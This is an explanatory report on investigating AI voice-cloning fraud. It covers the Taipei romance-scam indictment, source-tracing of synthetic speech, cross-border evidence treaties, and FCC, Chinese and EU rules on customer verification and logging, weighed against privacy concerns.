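On 2 September 2026, Taipei prosecutors indicted 57 people over a romance fraud that allegedly took at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people (Focus Taiwan, *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam*, 2026). They are seeking at least 25 years in prison for the alleged leader, Huang Chien-hao, and at least 18 for his wife. The case is pending and the allegations are unproven. After the indictment, the court kept Huang and one other defendant in custody and released four others on bail, including his wife (黃, *AI詐團5年海削上萬癡情男逾9億 首腦起訴續押、炫富辣妻200萬交保*, 2026).

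In *AI變聲助愛情詐騙逾9億 北檢起訴57人最重求刑25年以上* (林, 2026), the Central News Agency reports that the prosecutors describe something like a sales office. One team opened dating-app accounts with pictures of women. When a man responded, a second team told him that the woman was behind on her sales target and asked him to buy fish oil or a power bank for NT$1,000 to NT$2,000, about $30 to $60. The team then posted his details and chat history to a group, where members chose the team that would handle him next. Later requests were for phones, living expenses and medical bills.

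The ring's software engineer, surnamed Chung, allegedly built a voice changer that let any employee, male or female, sound like the young women in the pictures. The police say he built it from open-source templates (張, 2026, *AI變聲詐團騙9億！惡夫妻戴RM開法拉利 逼業績差小姐互舔生殖器*). Female staff recorded the voices for it. Bhatia, relying on Taiwanese newspapers, reports that the ring used 22 women's voices and that the police seized 67 computers containing the software.

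None of the published accounts mentions an AI company's records, and there was probably no voice vendor to request them from. *詐團省犯案成本？* (三立新聞網, 2026) reports that Chung also developed a chatbot that was gradually replacing the human chat staff. If the chatbot ran on a commercial model, its provider may have logs, but the reports don't name a provider.

Early in 2026, police investigating a fake-dating operation started from a victim, a Taipei office worker who had spent his entire savings of NT$5 million (about $157,000) on a girlfriend he had met through an app. The couple had been discussing marriage when she disappeared. The police then gathered evidence that allegedly pointed to Huang, but the press accounts don't specify which records led to him.

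Plenty of leads had nothing to do with the voice. The man had met his girlfriend in person, so the police could look for a real woman as well as an online account. Victims ordered goods through a web address the ring supplied, and the women handed the goods back for resale, according to 三立新聞網's *詐團AI擬真女聲詐上百萬！檢警第2波行動逮12人 5女公關移送北檢複訊* (2026). The shop's web address, the deliveries and the payments could each have led to somebody in the ring.

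The police raided the people using the voice changer before they reached the engineer who made it. They detained 18 people in the first raids in May, including Huang and his wife. On 2 July they detained another 12: eight women who had allegedly met victims, three business owners and the engineer.

### The ring's own records

In July, Taiwanese media reported about a dozen victims and losses of several million Taiwan dollars. Two months later, prosecutors alleged more than 20,000 victims and losses of at least NT$900 million. The raids probably explain much of the difference. The police had found a register with more than 20,000 entries on the victims' personalities and tastes, according to 東森美洲電視's *黑幫「大叔」AI嬌聲騙愛 2萬名癡男遭詐10億*. The women studied these notes before meeting a man.

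If the prosecutors' victim count comes from the register, some people on it may have lost very little. If all 20,000 had made one purchase at the top price of NT$2,000, the ring would have received NT$40 million, less than a twentieth of the alleged total, so most of the money must have come from men who paid repeatedly.

The register also led the police to people who might never have complained. When officers called some of the men in to give statements, the men were still worried that the woman would be arrested and wanted to help find her a lawyer.

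Chung allegedly wrote two more programs, one that connected the phone operators with the women who met victims, and one that tracked how much each of them brought in. Records from these programs could be better evidence than a vendor's generation log, because they might show which employee earned what, while a log would show only that an account produced some speech at a certain minute. Prosecutors also allege that managers punished staff who missed their targets, including with electric shocks, which gives former employees a reason to testify. It is not public how much the case relies on such records or testimony.

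Bhatia argues that voice comparison doesn't work against the ring's method because the women on the phone never existed, so investigators have no genuine recording to compare a call with. That is true for a victim or a bank during a call. The problem is much smaller after the raids, because the police could record the 22 employees, and the samples the employees made for the software may still be on the seized computers. A match would connect a saved call to the ring's software, but it wouldn't show which employee was speaking through it.

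The reported charges cover money laundering and fraud committed over the internet by three or more people. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove which model produced a voice, or that AI produced it at all.

### Identifying the model from the sound

When no company has a log, investigators can still try source tracing, which aims to identify the speech system that made a clip. Developers train a tracing program on clips from many systems, each labeled with its source. Most of these systems build the final sound wave from a compressed description of the speech, which leaves small regularities that people can't hear. The program converts each clip into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the conversion so that clips from the same system get similar lists and clips from different systems get different ones. The method in *Anchoring the Unknown* also learns a reference point for each system.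 The program can then assign a new clip to the system with the nearest reference point, or label it unknown if none is close enough.

Earlier programs could choose only among the systems in their training data. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) notes that these programs work under controlled conditions but fail on new generators. Programs that can label a clip "unknown" do better, but even the one in *Anchoring the Unknown* wrongly attributed about 2% of clips from unfamiliar systems to familiar ones.

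The 2% of unfamiliar clips that the program wrongly accepts matters more as more criminals use private software. Suppose police test 1,000 recordings, 900 from familiar systems and 100 from unfamiliar ones. At the setting that accepts 95% of familiar clips, the program accepts 855 familiar clips and wrongly accepts two unfamiliar ones. If the proportions are reversed, it accepts 95 familiar clips and 18 unfamiliar ones, so about one in six of the clips it assigns to a known system came from an unfamiliar one.

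The Taipei voice changer would have been a hard case. *Anchoring the Unknown* points out that many speech systems share a design and differ only in size or training data, and that programs meant to tell them apart easily confuse them. A program that Chung built from an open-source template might look like the template, another program built from it, or nothing familiar. At best, investigators could reasonably have hoped to learn the name of the template, which anybody could have downloaded.

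Many speech systems use a codec, software that compresses sound and rebuilds it. *Towards Neural Audio Codec Source Parsing* (2025) describes a method that estimates the codec's settings, such as how many times a second it samples the sound and how many bits it uses, rather than naming the codec. When a system is unfamiliar, these estimates could be more useful to investigators than the answer "unknown". They could help an engineer recognise the software on a seized computer, but they wouldn't lead the police to that computer.

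Phone calls make all of this less reliable. Detectors look for similar traces, so tests of them give some idea of the effect of a poor channel. In the VoxENES tests, saving clips as MP3 files at 64 kilobits per second raised one detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, close to guessing. An ordinary phone call often removes more of the high frequencies than that. Not every change to the audio hurts detection, though, and adding white noise lowered one detector's error rate to 17.4%.

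Source tracing may be more useful for connecting cases than for identifying the software. A variant called source verification compares two recordings and estimates whether the same system made both, so it doesn't need to have been trained on that system. If victims in two cities have recordings of calls made with the same unusual voice changer, the police can combine the investigations and pool the bank records. A match is much weaker evidence of a connection if both calls came from a popular open model, since thousands of unconnected people may be using it.

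In the roofing case, source tracing could mainly save the detective time. If the voicemail closely matches an open model, the detective has good reason to stop writing to voice vendors and focus on the sender's e-mail account and the student's bank account.

### Do logs push criminals towards open models?

Voice vendors that verify customers and keep logs give careful criminals a reason to go elsewhere. An offender who knows that a company stores every script can set up an open model in a weekend instead. One skilled person can also do this for many others, as Chung allegedly did for a whole office. On this view, stricter logging mostly collects data about honest customers and amateur criminals, because professionals stop using the vendors that keep logs.

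The published cases support only part of this. The magician who made the fake Biden recording said he used ElevenLabs, and according to the prosecutor, Dazhon Darien bought a subscription from a cloning website, although open cloning models already existed. Neither man was a professional fraudster, but organised groups also choose commercial services. The scam network that OpenAI said was in Cambodia used ChatGPT, and the studio with more than 20 dating apps used Claude.

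Members of Storm-2139, the group that Microsoft sued, could write their own relay software, and people could already make images with open models at home. They still stole customers' keys to use Microsoft's service, presumably because it was better or easier to sell. Criminals who want to avoid a provider's records can also use stolen accounts or resellers, so a company that logs more may push some of them toward those instead.

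These cases are a skewed sample. OpenAI and Anthropic can see misuse of their own services and publish reports about it, but nobody can monitor software running on private computers in the same way. The Taipei voice changer became public only because the police raided the ring, and other groups may be using open models undetected.

It is also unclear whether the Taipei ring built its own software to avoid logs. According to 三立新聞網, the chatbot was meant to cut costs, and the voice changer had a business purpose, since it let whoever was on shift talk to any victim. A group worried about records is unlikely to have kept a register of 20,000 victims and a program tracking its staff's takings.

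Switching to open models also has drawbacks for criminals. The offender loses the vendor's technical support and keeps the model, the voice samples and the finished audio on a computer that police may eventually seize. If the offender buys access from someone who runs an open model for others, that operator becomes a provider with paying customers and may log their prompts, as Storm-2139 did.

When criminals switch from a vendor's AI service to a model on their own computer, investigators probably lose less than it first appears, because the criminals most likely to switch would have signed up with a false name and a stolen card. The vendor does lose the chance to notice the scam and close the account. The stronger argument for logging is that it helps trace offenders who plan less carefully, and there seem to be many of them.

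No public survey seems to count which voice tools fraudsters use, but source tracing could help produce one. Errors that would be unacceptable when identifying a single clip matter less when estimating proportions across thousands, provided researchers measure the errors and correct for them. Researchers could compare saved scam calls from before and after a vendor tightened its checks to see whether the share made with open models rose. Banks that record calls to their customer lines may already have enough recordings to try this.

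## When the suspect, the company or the money is abroad

If the calling company, the e-mail host and the cryptocurrency exchanges in the roofing case are all American, the detective can use a subpoena or a warrant to seek records from each of them. An Ohio court order has no direct force over a company in Switzerland or Singapore, so the detective usually needs a foreign government's help. The company may choose to answer without it, but doing so could break its own country's privacy law.

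### Calls that come from abroad

When a call enters the United States from another country, the gateway provider is usually the last company in the trace that the FCC can easily punish. The foreign carrier behind it faces mostly commercial pressure, since the FCC can order American carriers to refuse its calls. In the Blue-Grace case, for example, the FCC wrote to the gateway provider, not to the company that had ignored the trace request.

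Foreign carriers are cheap to set up and use. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes businesses with few staff, rented servers, online sign-ups and virtual offices, and puts the wholesale price of a call to a US mobile phone at less than a cent a minute. American robocallers also route calls through these carriers and back into the US, so a trace that ends abroad doesn't prove that the caller is abroad.

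A trace can end at a US carrier even when the caller is abroad. The share of traces that end abroad has fallen sharply since 2020, but that drop probably overstates any fall in foreign crime. According to USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025), criminals moved from foreign internet carriers to SIM boxes inside the United States as tracing and blocking improved. A caller in another country can operate those boxes over the internet. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a significant share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, start overseas.

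### Asking another government

The traditional way to get records from abroad is mutual legal assistance. Suppose the e-mail account in the roofing case is with a Swiss company. An American prosecutor drafts a request, and the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs checks it and sends it to the Swiss authorities. They review it under Swiss law, order the company to produce the records and send them to the United States.

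In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. There seems to be no comparable figure for American requests to other countries, so ten months is only a rough guide. At that pace, a request sent on 9 March 2026 would bring an answer in January 2027. If the login address in that answer belonged to an internet provider in a third country, a second request would take until November 2027. The provider might have deleted its logs around November 2026, before the detective knew to ask it to save them.

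The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime with about 80 members, reduces this risk for companies the detective already knows about. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point, and police can ask another member to have data preserved for at least 60 days while they prepare a full request. Police forces also share information informally, which is much quicker, but prosecutors may still need a formal request before they can use the material in court.

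### Faster routes

Governments have agreed several ways to shorten the wait, mostly by letting investigators send an order straight to a company in another country.

| Route | Who can use it | Time to answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Most countries, by treaty or case by case | No common deadline; often many months | Long established |
| CLOUD Act agreements | The United States with Britain and with Australia | Depends on the order | In force since 2022 and 2024 |
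| EU e-Evidence Regulation | All EU countries except Denmark | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | In application since 18 August 2026 |
| Second protocol to the Budapest Convention | Members that ratify it | 30 days for subscriber records requested directly | Needs five ratifications; Serbia and Japan were the first, in 2023 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Countries that ratify it | No fixed deadline | Needs 40 ratifications |

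The CLOUD Act confirms that an American company must produce data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. It also allows agreements like Britain's, which cover only serious crimes. The United States and Canada announced negotiations for one in 2022.

These agreements mainly help foreign police, because so many of the companies are American. In the first two years of the British agreement, Britain sent more than 20,000 requests and the United States sent 63, according to figures the Justice Department gave Congress. Nearly all of Britain's requests were for live interception. American orders under the agreement may not target people in Britain, so it would be of little help to an American detective looking for a fraudster in Manchester. The detective could use it to ask a British company about a customer in a third country.

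The EU's e-Evidence Regulation goes further by letting a prosecutor in one EU country order a company in another to produce subscriber records, or an IP address needed only to identify a user. Orders for content and other traffic data need a judge's approval and are limited to more serious offences and certain listed ones, mostly online crimes. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. A fraud investigator would normally wait up to ten days for the data, because the eight-hour deadline covers threats to life, safety or critical infrastructure. Investigators can also order a company to preserve data for 60 days, and for another 30 if needed.

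Companies outside the EU that serve customers there must name a representative to receive these orders, so American voice vendors should be covered. It isn't certain that every AI company is, because the rules apply to communications services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A vendor that keeps its customers' clips and cloned voices probably qualifies, and a chatbot with saved conversations may too, but the rules don't mention AI. They exclude financial services, so police still have to get bank records through an older EU procedure that can take 120 days.

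The system has been in use for less than four months, which is too short a time to judge it, and no EU-wide count of orders seems to be public. Governments must send the European Commission their first annual statistics by the end of March 2027. The main test will be whether small companies answer on time, since the large platforms already have staff who handle police requests.

The second protocol to the Budapest Convention would extend direct requests beyond Europe. Investigators could ask a company in another member country for subscriber records and expect them within 30 days. But a country can opt out of that part when it joins. The United States, where most of the records are, has signed the protocol but has not ratified it, as far as is publicly known.

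### The UN convention and the objection to speed

The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and about 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and it does not seem to have reached forty yet. The UN's conventions on organised crime and on corruption each took between two and three years to take effect after opening for signature.

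Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, among others, object that the convention covers more than cybercrime. Members would help one another collect electronic evidence of any offence punishable by four or more years in prison, and some governments punish criticism of the state or same-sex relationships that severely. Those governments could then use a procedure designed for tracing voice clones to identify anonymous bloggers.

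Supporters answer that a country may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, and that nothing in the text permits the suppression of human rights. They also point out that many poorer countries have no treaty with the states where the big companies are based, and that their fraud victims have little chance of justice today.

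The safeguard is weak because states may refuse a request but don't have to. A democracy would probably refuse to hand over a dissident's e-mail records, but an exile living in another repressive state is protected only if that state is willing to refuse. Mutual legal assistance is slow partly because two governments check each request, and faster routes save time by dropping or shortening one of the checks. Under the EU rules, for instance, investigators normally notify the company's home country of orders for content but not of orders for a name and address, which may be all a hostile investigator needs.

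Fraud investigators could get most of what they want from a rule that allowed fast access only when the conduct is a crime in both countries. The rule would still cover the roofing fraud, since tricking a firm out of $38,500 is illegal almost everywhere. It would exclude most of the cases that worry rights groups, but not one in which a journalist is falsely accused of fraud.

### The Montreal call centres

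In February 2025 a grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians over calls to elderly Americans. According to the IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025), prosecutors allege that the group took more than $21 million from victims in over 40 states between the summer of 2021 and June 2024. One caller would pose as a grandchild arrested after a car crash, and another as the grandchild's lawyer. Someone posing as a bail bondsman would then collect cash from the victim's home.

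The case often appears in lists of AI crimes, but the published evidence that it involved AI is weak. The AI Incident Database files it under a headline alleging voice cloning, but two of the news stories stored there describe the indictment in detail without mentioning AI: NBC News' *$21M stolen from hundreds of U.S. retirees in 'grandparent scam,' prosecutors say* (2025) and USA Today's *Scammers accused of preying upon worried grandparents* (2025). Prosecutors don't mention it in their announcements either. The confusion may come from reports such as WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents*, which moves from the charges to grandparent scams in general, where voice cloning is a common worry. The calls also began in 2021, before convincing voice cloning was a cheap online service.

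NBC News reports that the callers allegedly used technology to make calls from Quebec look American and kept changing numbers by swapping SIM cards. A traceback of one call could have ended at a US phone company with no record linking the call to Montreal.

Canadian police raided several call centres on 4 June 2024 and found many of the defendants on the phone to elderly people in Virginia. At Jimmy Ylimaki's desk, they also found lists of Americans with their ages and incomes, according to the IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with "grandparent scam" indictment* (2026). Prosecutors haven't explained how investigators found the call centres. They had separately charged nine other people, seven of them living in the United States. Any of these people could have led investigators to Montreal, as could phone or money records.

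Getting the suspects into an American court took much longer than arresting them. Canadian police arrested 23 of the 25 on 4 March 2025, and the alleged leader, Gareth West, was in custody by July, according to Money.ca. A year after the arrests, only Ylimaki had reached the Vermont court. VermontBiz's *Grandparent scam arraignment for first defendant* reports that he fled to Costa Rica, researched extradition, and chose Nicaragua because it had historically refused American requests. Nicaragua removed him anyway, and he appeared in court on 24 March 2026. The others were in Canada, where they could contest extradition through the courts.

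Ylimaki first pleaded not guilty but has since pleaded guilty (Lapierre, 2026, *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty*). The other 24 remain accused, as do seven more Canadians named in a second indictment. A grand jury charged the seven in secret almost six months before police arrested them in May 2026 (IRS, 2026, *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged*).

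An older case suggests that extradition can work if prosecutors can wait. The U.S. Secret Service (2025) announced the sentencing of Phillipe Gravel-Nadon, a Canadian extradited from Colombia, over a similar scam that ended in May 2021. He was the sixth and last defendant, sentenced four years after the last calls.

### The fake Marco Rubio

Someone used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, but nobody has identified a suspect to extradite. In mid-June 2025 the impostor opened an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*, which draws on a State Department cable, reports that the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails. The department warned its embassies on 3 July, according to Fortune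 (2025).

The display name doesn't help identify the person, because a Signal user can type anything there, and ASIS International notes that the address doesn't work. The company behind Signal is American, so investigators can subpoena it without a foreign government's help, but it keeps very little data. The only account data in the subpoena responses it has published were the time an account was created and the date it last connected. Investigators could also look for the phone number behind the account, which might lead to a prepaid SIM card in any country.

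The voicemails could be better evidence, since a voice vendor can search for the audio. But three of the five people approached were foreign ministers, so some of the evidence may be on phones that belong to other governments, which have reasons not to let the FBI examine them.

The cable compared the episode with earlier impersonations of senior officials that the FBI was already investigating, according to KION, and described the likely aim as access to information or accounts. Getting either requires no payment, so investigators don't have the money trail that is usually their best lead. American authorities hadn't identified the impostor by July 2025. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to the State Department asking who it suspected. No one seems to have been publicly named or charged since.

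### The scam-centre arrests

In April 2026 police in Dubai arrested 275 people and police in Thailand arrested one in an operation against at least nine scam centres. The FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security also took part. The centres allegedly drew victims into fake friendships or romances and then persuaded them to invest in cryptocurrency on false platforms.

Prosecutors don't mention AI in *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (IRS, 2026). Individual workers at these centres may well have used chatbots to write messages, as the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned did, but nobody has said so publicly.

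FBI agents in San Diego found victims through online complaints, interviewed them, and analysed bank and cryptocurrency records. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied what prosecutors call "critical information". Prosecutors don't describe it, but Meta could have had account names, login addresses or links between profiles.

The Dubai police ran a parallel investigation, which probably saved a lot of time. They could make arrests under their own law and with their own evidence, without waiting for American records to arrive through formal channels. Only three of the 275 people arrested in Dubai were defendants in the San Diego cases. Prosecutors in those cases charged six people in all, two of whom are fugitives. None of the six had been convicted when the charges became public.

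This kind of cooperation depends on the government where the scammers work. Dubai, Thailand and China all chose to help. The three men accused of the $129 million executive fraud were arrested in Spain and Britain, which cooperate with American prosecutors. An operator who stays in a country that won't help can avoid arrest even when the records identify them.

### Putting pressure on foreign carriers

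The U.S. Congress is considering a Senate bill, the *Foreign Robocall Elimination Act* (2025), which would create a taskforce of officials, phone companies and consumer advocates. The taskforce would find out which countries send the most illegal robocalls, how to encourage them to adopt caller authentication, and what incentives might persuade them to work with American police. It would have to start within 270 days of the law taking effect and report within another 360, so its advice could come almost 21 months after the law takes effect.

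A bond, which a phone company would forfeit if it let illegal calls through, could change carriers' behaviour sooner than the rest of the legislation. The Senate bill had no bond when it was introduced in August 2025, but by May 2026 the Congressional Research Service described a version requiring companies to post $100,000 before sending calls in the United States. The House version would let the FCC demand up to that amount if it found a bond necessary. An insurer backing the bond would want to know who is behind the company, so investigators might gain another record of its owners. But small honest carriers could struggle to raise the money, while a large criminal carrier could afford it.

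A Senate committee sent an amended bill to the full Senate on 1 June 2026. Neither chamber seems to have passed it, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't act before the session ends in early January 2027.

The FCC's proposal on vetting upstream companies could do more to help identify the people behind the fraud. It would cover every kind of provider, a term the FCC (2026) defines to include resellers. In the Blue-Grace case, the FCC could then have obtained identity documents for the owners of TheSwissXperts from RGTN in New York, without asking Switzerland. The FCC would still have had to learn from TheSwissXperts who was behind GUGUcompany.

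The FCC has also considered labelling calls that come from abroad. A coalition of small phone companies objects to this and related proposals as costly, technically infeasible and bad for privacy, according to Mondaq. A label would help the person answering more than the investigator. The bookkeeper might have checked before paying if the screen had shown that the call, supposedly from a boss in Ohio, came from abroad. But the label would presumably also appear when the real boss called from abroad.

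Since 2024, the FCC has had a formal designation for groups that keep reappearing, meant to alert regulators and carriers in other countries. It first applied the designation to a group it calls Royal Tiger, which has people and companies in the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and India. The FCC accuses the group of carrying calls that impersonated banks, utilities and government agencies. The designation itself imposes no fine. It gives carriers in other countries names to check before they accept a new customer, but it helps only if they choose to check.

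## How much should companies record, and who may see it

A faster treaty helps only if the company abroad still has the record. Governments can make that more likely by telling companies what to ask their customers and how long to keep the answers. So far they have done this unevenly. American banks have to verify who opens an account, and American phone companies have to know their customers but can mostly decide how. No US federal law seems to require a voice vendor to verify or know its customers.

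### What phone companies must ask

An American carrier that puts a customer's calls on the public network must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep illegal callers off the network, including knowing its customers. The FCC has never listed the measures it requires. An older rule requires carriers that bill for long-distance calls to keep records for 18 months of the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the call's date, time and length. That rule dates from a time when carriers charged for each call, so it may not cover a small internet-calling company that charges a flat rate.

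The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), proposed on 30 April, would require carriers to collect a name, a physical address, a government ID number and a second phone number before connecting a new or renewing customer. High-volume customers would also have to say what the calls are for and give the IP address they will come from. The FCC is considering making carriers check these details against documents, such as a copy of an ID card or a company's formation papers, and keep everything for four years after the customer leaves. It chose four years because the government has that long to act against illegal spoofing.

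The proposal also lists warning signs that should make a carrier check a customer more closely: a virtual office, a newly created e-mail address or website, and payment in cryptocurrency. The Delaware cleaning business in the roofing case might well have shown one or two of these signs.

A carrier that broke the rule would face a base fine of $2,500 per illegal call. At that rate, Lingo would have owed $9.9 million for the 3,978 fake Biden calls it put on the network, rather than the $1 million it paid. The total could have been lower, because the FCC usually counts only a sample of calls. The identity checks would have added little in the New Hampshire case, because Lingo already knew its customer.

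The public comment period ended on 27 July, and the FCC doesn't seem to have adopted the rule since. Its November 2026 decisions cover which companies can get phone numbers directly, but not what a carrier must ask the person placing the calls. Internet-calling companies will need new national-security certifications to get numbers this way (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The FCC also barred three Chinese state carriers from direct access (Mack 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

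### What AI companies must record

China has the strictest rules. Since January 2023 it has regulated "deep synthesis", its official term for using AI to generate or alter text, sound and images. Providers must verify users' real identities through a mobile number, an identity card number, a business registration code or a national online service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*. A mobile number is enough because Chinese carriers register SIM cards to named people. Providers must also stop unverified users from publishing anything, store network logs and report illegal content to the authorities. The rules cover voice vendors, since the text on CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, lists voice synthesis and voice imitation among the services that must label their output.

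Since September 2025, Chinese providers have also had to put a hidden label in the metadata of each generated file. Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the label to contain the provider's name or code and a content number. Companies that sell access through an API must comply too, because the accompanying technical standard counts them as providers, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

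A label like that could have helped in New Hampshire. Kramer e-mailed the finished audio to Voice Broadcasting, so investigators could get the file itself, not just a recording of a phone call. If the file had carried a vendor's name and a content number, they could have asked the vendor which account received it. But re-saving a file in another format can remove the label, and a voicemail never has one.

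China's six-month log rule for AI providers applies only when a user asks for content without a visible label. The provider may supply it, but must make the user responsible for labelling and keep the relevant logs for at least six months, according to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires companies that run networks to keep network logs for six months, though these needn't include every script a customer typed.

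The EU's AI Act also has a six-month minimum, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police assess evidence. Voice cloning isn't on the high-risk list. High-risk systems must record events automatically so that people can check how they behave. These logging duties were due to start in August 2026, but Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* notes that EU negotiators have provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. For most of these systems, the new date is December 2027.

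Another part of the Act does cover voice vendors. Since August 2026 it has required providers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise it, though products already on sale got a few more months to comply. The mark has to show that the content is artificial, but it doesn't have to identify the vendor or the account.

In the United States, Congress is considering the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would make it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to defraud someone using a "digital impersonation". Biometric Update reports that the bill would also have the government's standards agency convene a working group to write best practices for detecting and tracing such impersonations. Vendors would not have to follow them, so a vendor could still keep no logs.

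| Rule | Identify customers? | Keep logs? | Covers voice vendors? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC customer-check rule | Yes, by any effective method | No set list or period | No | In force |
| FCC proposal | Yes, with address and ID number | Identity records, for four years after the customer leaves | No | Proposed |
| China's deep synthesis and labelling rules | Yes | Yes, for at least six months in some cases | Yes | In force |
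| EU AI Act, logging | No | Yes, for at least six months, for high-risk systems | Not for voice cloning | Mostly postponed to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, marking | No | No | Yes | In application since August 2026 |
| US cloud proposal | Foreign customers only | Identity records | No, but it would cover computers that offenders rent | Never adopted, as far as is publicly known |

### The cloud proposal that stalled

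If an offender runs an open-weight model on a rented computer, the rental company could know who they are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). It came from a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rent American servers. The proposal also covered foreign customers who train large AI models.

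A cloud company has to ask every customer for some information to learn which ones are foreign, so the rule would have affected Americans too. But Americans might have had to give only a plausible American address, which a foreign fraudster could also have supplied.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025, and the department doesn't seem to have finalised it since. In November 2026 the department issued a separate rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this rule requires export licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas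 one is more than enough to clone a voice.

### What thirty days would have cost

The FCC received answers to its subpoenas in the fake Biden case 10, 17, 59 and 66 days after the calls of 21 January 2024. If every company involved had automatically deleted its records after 30 days, and nobody had asked for an exception, the records of the calls would have been deleted before the last two answers arrived.

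| Date in 2024 | Days after the calls | What happened | Under 30-day deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 10 | The Industry Traceback Group named Lingo and Life | Records still there |
| 7 February | 17 | Life named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer | Records still there |
| 23 February | 33 | NBC published the magician's account of making the recording | A voice vendor's log from 20 January would have gone on 19 February |
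| 20 March | 59 | Kramer and the magician handed over messages and a payment screenshot | Company copies gone, unless the two men had saved their own |
| 27 March | 66 | Lingo supplied its call records | Records gone since 20 February |

Investigators would still have had Kramer's name, because they got it on day 17. They would have lost Lingo's records of the 3,978 calls and their A attestations, the basis of the FCC's case against Lingo. The loss on day 59 is less certain, because Kramer and the magician answered from their own accounts, and people keep old e-mails for years regardless of what a phone company does.

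A preservation request would have solved most of this. Investigators knew about Lingo by day 10 and could have had its records preserved with three weeks to spare. They could also have written to ElevenLabs in late January, when the press was already reporting that the voice probably came from its software. If they had waited until the magician went public, they would have been four days too late.

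Even keeping logs for six months would not have been enough in the Pikesville case. The police apparently learned about the cloning website only from Dazhon Darien's phone, at least nine months after he subscribed. How long a company needs to keep logs depends mostly on how long the police take to find out which company to ask, and with voice vendors that may take a very long time.

### The case against keeping more

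Nearly all the people in these logs have done nothing wrong. If a different ChatGPT user had been behind each of the FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, that would be only about one in 36,000 of the service's roughly 800 million weekly users. The true number of offenders may be ten times higher, but that would still be only one in 3,600. A rule that made OpenAI keep every conversation for a year would mostly preserve the conversations of people who committed no fraud.

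Conversations with chatbots can be more revealing than e-mail. People ask about a lump, a debt or whether to leave a husband, often because they don't want to ask anyone they know. They also paste in messages from other people, who never agreed to have them recorded. A voice vendor's files include samples of customers' voices, which customers can't change after a theft as they could a password.

Stored data also leaks. In 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had copied about six months of call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users, which it had collected to check their ages. The FCC's proposal would create similar files at every carrier that connects customers, including very small ones. A thief could use them to open bank accounts in other people's names, as the Hong Kong group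 did with eight stolen identity cards.

Anonymity has lawful uses too. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, because some people will speak only if nobody can punish them for it. Anonymous phones protect people in a similar way. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union said the FCC's plan would hurt poor people and victims of domestic violence, and compared it to phone registration in authoritarian countries (Cox, 2026, *FCC Wants to Kill Burner Phones*). Groups that support abuse survivors warn that the plan could make it harder for survivors to get or keep a phone safely (Sood, 2026, *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones*).

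Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC's New 'Robocall Plan' Is Really About Dramatically Undermining* (2026) reports wider opposition to the plan in August. The site is hostile to the FCC, but its complaint that the government doesn't collect its fines fits what happened in 2024. Collecting more customer data won't help much if nobody acts on the names.

The FCC also asks whether identity records would help against drug trafficking, espionage and influence operations, none of which requires an illegal call. That's a reasonable question, but it's also usually how a database built for one purpose comes to be used for others. China's rules show how far this can go, since the system that lets police trace a cloned voice to a fraudster lets them trace a satirical video about an official to its author just as easily.

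The checks may not stop enough crime to justify all this. Liu and Quintin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue in *The FCC's Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme* that they won't, and Quintin told Cox that most scammers could easily fake documents or identities. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, found no evidence in 2016 that registering SIM cards reduces crime, though its members have a reason to oppose the checks because they would pay for them. Greece has required identification for prepaid SIMs since 2009, yet the ring that police broke up near Athens in September 2026 allegedly spent the summer phoning victims in cloned voices.

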